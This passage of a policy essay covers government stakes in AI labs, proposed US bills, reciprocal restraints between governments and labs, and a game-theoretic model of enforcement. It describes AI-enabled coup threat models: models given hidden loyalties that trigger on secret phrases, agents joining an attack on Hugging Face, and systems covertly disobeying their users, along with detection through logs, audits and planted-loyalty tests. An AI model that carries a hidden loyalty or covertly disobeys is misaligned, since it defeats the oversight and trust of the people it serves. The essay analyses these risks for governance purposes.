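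A similar stake in Anthropic would cost around $200 billion at the company's $2 trillion valuation, and the founders could still outvote the government. The OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors. The bigger danger is the conflict of interest. An administration that owned part of a lab would lose money by delaying that lab's models and gain by delaying a rival's. It could also ask for cheap shares in return for a contract or an export licence.

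Congress can limit government purchases of shares in labs by refusing the money or prohibiting the purchases. Agencies need specific legal authority to acquire a corporation that will act as an arm of government, but a minority stake probably falls outside that rule. Other shareholders could sue directors who sold the government shares too cheaply. Ordinary taxpayers usually can't sue over federal spending.

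If the government owned part of a lab, the Constitution would not necessarily bind the lab as it binds a government agency. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that the First Amendment binds the railway company Amtrak, because the government created it for public purposes and permanently controls most of its board. A lab that was 10% government-owned would almost certainly remain private under that test.

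### Bills that would limit government use

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed writing the two disputed restrictions into law. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that her AI Guardrails Act would ban AI-aided mass surveillance of Americans. It would also bar AI from using lethal force without human input, and from launching or detonating a nuclear weapon on its own. Slotkin argues that such a law might have prevented the dispute with Anthropic.

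The bill would address the government's objection on democratic grounds, because elected legislators would set the limits. Its effect would depend on how it defined its terms. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour provides human input, but has only 36 seconds for each target. A surveillance ban would do little if agencies could search data they had bought instead.

In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would mainly limit labs rather than the government. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from labs, and let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement promises due process but mentions no limit on the government's own use of AI. The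 sponsors are still seeking comments on the text, so they could add one.

Slotkin hoped her bill would start a debate about AI contracts in the annual defence spending bill, which Congress almost always passes. The fiscal year 2026 version already included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

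### What the limits would need

Congress should apply the limits to the agencies, whichever model they use. A restriction in Anthropic's contract stops applying once the Pentagon switches to another lab's model, an open-weight model or one the government built. The law should treat purchased data as surveillance data and restrict searches of large groups without individual suspicion. For weapons, it should require the person who approves an attack to have enough time and information to reject it.

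Someone outside the agency also has to be able to check what it does. Agencies could keep secure records of how they use AI, and auditors with clearances could examine a sample. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would suit this job because the president cannot dismiss its head. The office could report violations to the intelligence and armed services committees.

Private lawsuits are a weak safeguard against secret surveillance. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers and journalists because they could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. But a lab that receives an order knows about it and can show how the order would harm it. Congress could give labs a right to contest an order they believe is illegal, in a closed hearing if the evidence is secret.

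A lab that uses this right needs protection from punishment. Congress could amend section 4713 so that an open disagreement over contract terms does not count as a supply-chain risk. Except in a real emergency, the Pentagon should have to show a domestic company its evidence and give it time to respond before designating it. An emergency designation could expire after three weeks unless a judge extended it. A court can meet that deadline. Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. Without a deadline, a company may wait much longer. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on the other designation.

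The Pentagon also needs protection, so suppliers should have to state their restrictions before signing a contract, apply them without requiring the power to approve individual operations, and keep providing the agreed service for a fixed period if the relationship ends. Six months, the longest phase-out Trump allowed in February, might be a reasonable minimum for systems that troops already depend on.

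## Restraints that bind governments and labs at the same time

If a law restrains only the government, a lab's leaders can still misuse the same models, and restraining only the lab gives officials more power over a technology they may want for themselves. Reciprocal restraint is meant to avoid both problems by having a government or a lab accept a limit on condition that the other accepts one too. The worst case it addresses is a seizure of power, in which a head of government, a lab's leaders, or both together use AI to get around elections, courts and the other checks described so far.

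### Orders that nobody refuses

Even a powerful ruler needs other people to carry out orders. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely someone is to refuse or expose it. Suppose an illegal operation needs 1,000 soldiers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is about 0.004% (0.99^1000). Real soldiers influence one another, so the true chance could be much higher. But if 1,000 drones run copies of one model, whoever controls its training may have only one refusal to overcome. Copies don't always act alike. For example, only about 700 of the 1,200 agents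 on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, although nobody had trained those agents to obey a single person.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, describes how such a plot might work. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. A lab's leaders could give a model a hidden loyalty to themselves, and the army that bought it might not find that loyalty in testing. If the model later helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A small group could also keep the best models for itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack opponents until it was strong enough to take over.

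This argument depends on AI doing far more of a state's work than it did in 2026. Armies have good reasons to adopt it slowly, and drones still need people to fuel and repair them. But a state could automate without anyone plotting to take power. An army might do so because its enemies have, and a ministry because software costs less than clerks. If a leader later wanted to defy the courts, most of the people who could have refused to help would already be gone.

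*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how institutions come to depend on AI without anyone plotting it. It proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth centre of power in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, without claiming that these systems are conscious or should count as persons. A system qualifies if others treat its outputs as decisions, have to plan around them and can't easily bypass them. In one example, a British welfare department's software wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result because the staff they dealt with relied on the software too.

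The paper calls for checks and balances among all four centres of power. It also distinguishes physical force from economic power, legal authority and control over information. This distinction is useful because a lab could gain great influence over what people believe long before it controlled any weapons. Treating AI as a separate actor is less helpful for preventing a coup, since it can draw attention away from the person whose orders the system follows.

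Dario Amodei shares much of the worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he fears that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He writes that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but could still manipulate their many users. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered the essay on 26 January. Anthropic was already resisting the Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions by then, so Amodei, its chief executive, had a stake in what limits governments should face.

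### Rules, tests, logs and shared access

Davidson and colleagues want labs and governments to agree on rules of use before anyone has this much power. One rule would be that no model should help anyone seize power illegally, whether the order comes from a president or the lab's chief executive. Labs would train their models to follow this rule, and governments would accept it in their contracts. A military AI system would then refuse a plainly illegal order, as a soldier should.

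The rule is hardest to apply in a constitutional crisis, when both sides say the law supports them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a follow-up from early June, Amodei suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an off switch for fully autonomous weapons, and also mentions training the weapons to recognise legitimate oversight. The switch seems safer, because a lab that had planted a hidden loyalty could also have tampered with that training. But an enemy who stole the switch could disarm the country, so using it should probably require several judges.

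Testing for hidden loyalties is difficult because a model might reveal one only after a secret phrase. If the phrase consisted of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, a tester who tried a billion phrases a second would need about 32 million years to try all 10^24 possibilities. So testers also have to examine the training data, the training code and the record of who changed them.

Logs would show who used the most capable models, for what purpose and with how much computing power. If several parties held copies, nobody could secretly delete an entry. For classified work, outside parties could hold only a short code computed from each record, called a fingerprint. The fingerprint would not reveal the record's contents, but if someone altered the record, the two would no longer match.

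A lab or an agency might also run a model without logging it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) mentions that an auditor could catch this by sending cryptographic puzzles to random chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work.

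Shared access would stop one group from having abilities that nobody else can match or even recognise. A legislature, for example, could use a strong model to search government records for signs of a plot. But a model good enough to defend a parliament's computers could also help a criminal attack them, so access would have to go to named institutions, with the usual safeguards against misuse. In his June essay, Amodei applies a similar principle to individuals and says that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the government uses in that case.

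Sources disagree about whether to concentrate AI development in a single project. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could eventually train frontier models in a joint public-private project, which he thinks could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. Davidson and colleagues warn against centralisation because whoever controlled the only advanced project would have exclusive access to its abilities. The partners in a joint project might watch one another, but only if each could inspect the training and leave without serious harm to itself. Several separate labs seem to protect better against a coup, even though competition gives them reasons to rush.

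### Limits in pairs

The table pairs each proposed limit on a lab with a corresponding limit on the government, and suggests who could verify each pair. The proposals were not originally put forward as a single bargain.

| Limit on the lab | Limit on the government | Who verifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden loyalty to its leaders or owners | No model trained to obey an officeholder personally | Independent testers with security clearances |
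| No executive can use large amounts of computing power off the record | No official can direct an armed drone force alone | Auditors at the lab, and a court-appointed panel for the military |
| No private stockpile of military hardware | No fully autonomous weapons used at home | Inspectors who report to the legislature |
| No use of its products to manipulate the public | No AI propaganda or mass surveillance aimed at citizens | Outside researchers for products, and the Government Accountability Office for agencies |
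| Accepts outside tests, and a block on a dangerous model | Blocks models only for dangers listed in law, and treats labs alike | A court, in each disputed case |
| Does not reserve its best models for its own leaders | Gives people it takes action against AI as capable as its own | Auditors at the lab, and the judge in each case |

The lab's duties in the second, third and fourth rows follow commitments that Amodei suggested in January, when he argued that ordinary corporate governance, which mainly protects shareholders and prevents fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies. The fifth row follows his June essay, in which he proposed letting the government block a model over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate those dangers. In return, he wanted protection against political favouritism. Days later, the Commerce Department's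 letter forced Anthropic to take two models offline without that protection in place.

A row may demand more of one side than the other. Anthropic would lose nothing by promising not to stockpile missiles, while an army that made the same promise might give up a useful weapon. A lab that accepted a block on its best model could lose billions, but an honest government should give up very little by treating labs alike. Governments and labs would therefore have to negotiate over the whole list rather than row by row.

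Verification also has to cover both governments and labs. An evaluator embedded in a lab could see whether the lab's executives were avoiding the logs, but not what an intelligence agency did with its own copy of the model.

### When a bargain enforces itself

A repeated game shows when each side would have a reason to keep its word. The numbers here are invented for illustration. In each round, which could be a year, the government and the lab each keep or break the deal. Both get 3 if both keep it. A side that breaks it alone gets 5 in that round, but the other side detects the breach with probability *p*. If it does, the deal collapses and both get 1 in every later round.

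The answer also depends on how much a side cares about the future, represented by the weight *w* it puts on the next round. If *w* is 0.8, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.4 today.

Breaking the deal once gains 2 immediately (5 − 3). If the other side detects it, the cheater loses 2 in every later round (3 − 1), and those losses are worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today. Restraint pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

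*p* × 2*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2, which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*)

The same condition holds for a side that plans to go on cheating until someone catches it.

| Chance of detecting a breach | Smallest weight at which restraint holds |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

Better inspection can therefore make up for impatience. Suppose a president has a 30% chance of leaving office before the next round and cares only about payoffs while in office. The weight the president gives to the next round is then at most 0.7, and restraint holds only if the chance of detection is at least 43% (1/0.7 − 1). A lab that might go bankrupt next year would be similarly unreliable.

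The economist Tyler Cowen argues for giving the government a limited role in AI so that it doesn't take total control. In *A simple model of AI governance*, a very short March 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government under any administration. But he expects a government that feels it has no control to "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants lasting forms of interference that improve safety somewhat and let officials both have and feel some control, but not too much.

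The game can represent his point if the deal gives the government only 2 a round, because it has no say over the labs. The government then gains 3 by breaking the deal and loses only 1 a round if the deal collapses. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would need a weight of at least 0.75 to keep the deal, compared with 0.5 when it gets 3 a round. Giving the government a modest role could make the deal considerably more stable.

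Cowen gives no evidence that officials would be satisfied with a modest role, and some might use it to demand more. His approach also poses a risk to the public, because a lab could offer officials briefings and ceremonies that make them feel in control but do nothing for safety. Officials who receive real test results and can block a model on narrow grounds have less reason to try to seize more control, and they can do more good.

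### Where the bargain breaks down

In the game, both sides can hurt each other equally. In reality, the government can shut down a lab's models within hours, while the lab's main threat is to stop selling. That threat is weak if a rival will take the contract, as OpenAI did when Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed. Suppose the government still gets a payoff of 2.5 a round after a collapse because it can buy elsewhere. To keep the deal, it must then put a weight of at least 0.8 on the next round if detection is certain, and 0.94 if the chance of detection is 25%. A lab with the only model of its kind would have the advantage instead.

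Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one lab's AI can't give anyone control of all those systems. But this also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that refuses to take part in an abuse. A statute could solve this by setting the same limits on the government's use of AI from any supplier.

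The game also assumes that there is always another round in which to punish a cheater, but a successful coup could give the winner control for good. Suppose a successful plotter gets 5 in every round from then on, a stopped plotter gets 1, and keeping the deal yields 3. Keeping the deal is then at least as good as attempting a coup only if the chance of being stopped is at least one-half, however patient the plotter is. Detection helps only if it comes before the coup succeeds, so an auditor who reads the logs every three months could catch ordinary breaches soon enough but a coup far too late.

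The third problem is collusion. A lab could secretly build a surveillance system for a president, who would block the lab's rivals in return. If each side got a payoff of 4, neither would want to report the deal. The public would be harmed, but it is not a player in the game. Mutual checks between a government and a lab therefore need outsiders who can check both.

Courts can't act until someone brings a case, and legislators from the president's party may prefer not to investigate. Rival labs have a commercial reason to expose favouritism and the skill to recognise a suspicious model, but the president could keep them quiet by giving them contracts too.

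Employees may be the first to learn of a plot, because somebody has to train the model or install it. This check weakens as labs and agencies rely more on AI, because automation replaces those employees. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend protecting lab employees who report dangers to the appropriate government offices. Employees should also be able to report to a court or to members of both parties in the legislature, in case the plot involves the president and the office they would otherwise use answers to the president.

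Several independent watchers are much better than one. If a court, a legislature, a rival lab and a group of employees each had a 30% chance of discovering a plot in time, there would be a 76% chance (1 − 0.7^4) that at least one of them did. That would be enough to deter the plotter in the coup example, though a single watcher's 30% would not. But if all four relied on the same falsified log, the chance could fall back towards 30%.

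### Does a company have the standing to do this?

As in the Pentagon dispute, critics can object on democratic grounds that a private lab has no standing to restrain elected officials, even in exchange for limits on itself. The account of legitimacy in *The Digital Gorilla* supports them. It bases a state's legitimacy on its constitution and the rule of law, and a company's on competition, contracts and its duties to shareholders. None of the company's sources of legitimacy gives a lab a mandate to decide how a country conducts policing or war.

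One reply is that an election gives officials limited powers for a limited time. A president who uses AI to cancel the next election has no mandate to do so, and a lab that refuses to help is protecting the voters' choice. This argument is convincing for an obvious coup, but much less so when a lab's leaders dislike a lawful policy and call it a power grab.

A lab can also reply, as in the Pentagon dispute, that it is only declining to sell something, but if only one or two labs can make the tool, their refusal comes close to a veto. Amodei points out in his June essay that companies such as the East India Company have taken on the powers of a state. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and the history he cites is as good a reason to limit labs as to let them help limit governments.

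The best answer to this objection is for the legislature to pass the limits on both sides and for the courts to interpret them. A lab's role would be limited to reporting suspected breaches and refusing disputed orders until a judge rules. It couldn't add secret restrictions of its own, because a military system that covertly disobeyed its lawful users would have the kind of hidden loyalty that the rules forbid. The objection holds against a private veto, but it has little force against a lab that uses a right the legislature gave it.

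### Making mutual limits enforceable

The duties of both governments and labs should be set in statute, because a voluntary promise is too easy to withdraw, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause. Both sets of duties should take effect on the same day. If the lab's duties start first, the government already has what it wanted and may lose interest in its own.

A breach should not end the whole deal, as it does in the game. If an agency spied on citizens, releasing labs from safety tests in response would harm the public a second time. The agency should lose money or access to the model, and the officials responsible should lose their jobs. A lab that broke the rules should face fines and restrictions on its most capable models, while the limits on surveillance stayed in place.

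Penalties that grow with the offence also help when inspectors make mistakes. If inspectors wrongly reported a breach in 5% of years, and any report ended the deal, the deal would have about a 60% chance of lasting a decade (0.95^10). A short suspension with a quick appeal would let both sides recover from a false alarm.

The system should alert the court, the legislature and the auditors within minutes if someone switches off the logs, runs a top model without safeguards or deploys military AI domestically. The operation should then stop until people from two branches of government approve it. During an invasion or a major cyberattack, the rules could let defensive systems continue while those people decide.

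Labs can measure how well their tests work. One team could plant hidden loyalties in copies of a model, and another team, which doesn't know what to look for, could try to find them. If the searchers found 5 of 20, the game's *p* might be about 25% for loyalties of that sort, and it would probably be lower for those planted by a more skilled team. An outside body should choose the planted cases so a lab can't make its tests look good by picking easy ones.

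Some jobs should stay with people even when AI could do them more cheaply. A legislature could require human officers from separate chains of command to approve any use of force against citizens, and require human officials to count votes and sign arrest warrants. These officers and officials would also need protection if they refused an order.

These restraints take staff, money and legal powers that are slow to build. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should gather information and build testing capacity before the risks are unmistakable, because there may be no time afterwards. They expect this to cost taxpayers some money but to burden companies very little. But their plan would mainly strengthen the government. A reciprocal version would also give the legislature's auditors similar powers over the government's own use of AI, starting at the same time.

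Access to chips could give both governments and labs a reason to accept restraints. Belfield proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. This condition would be hard to avoid because many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies. It could also apply to government data centres, including military ones. An independent body would have to control the approvals, because a president who could cut off every lab's chips would have little need to bargain with any of them.
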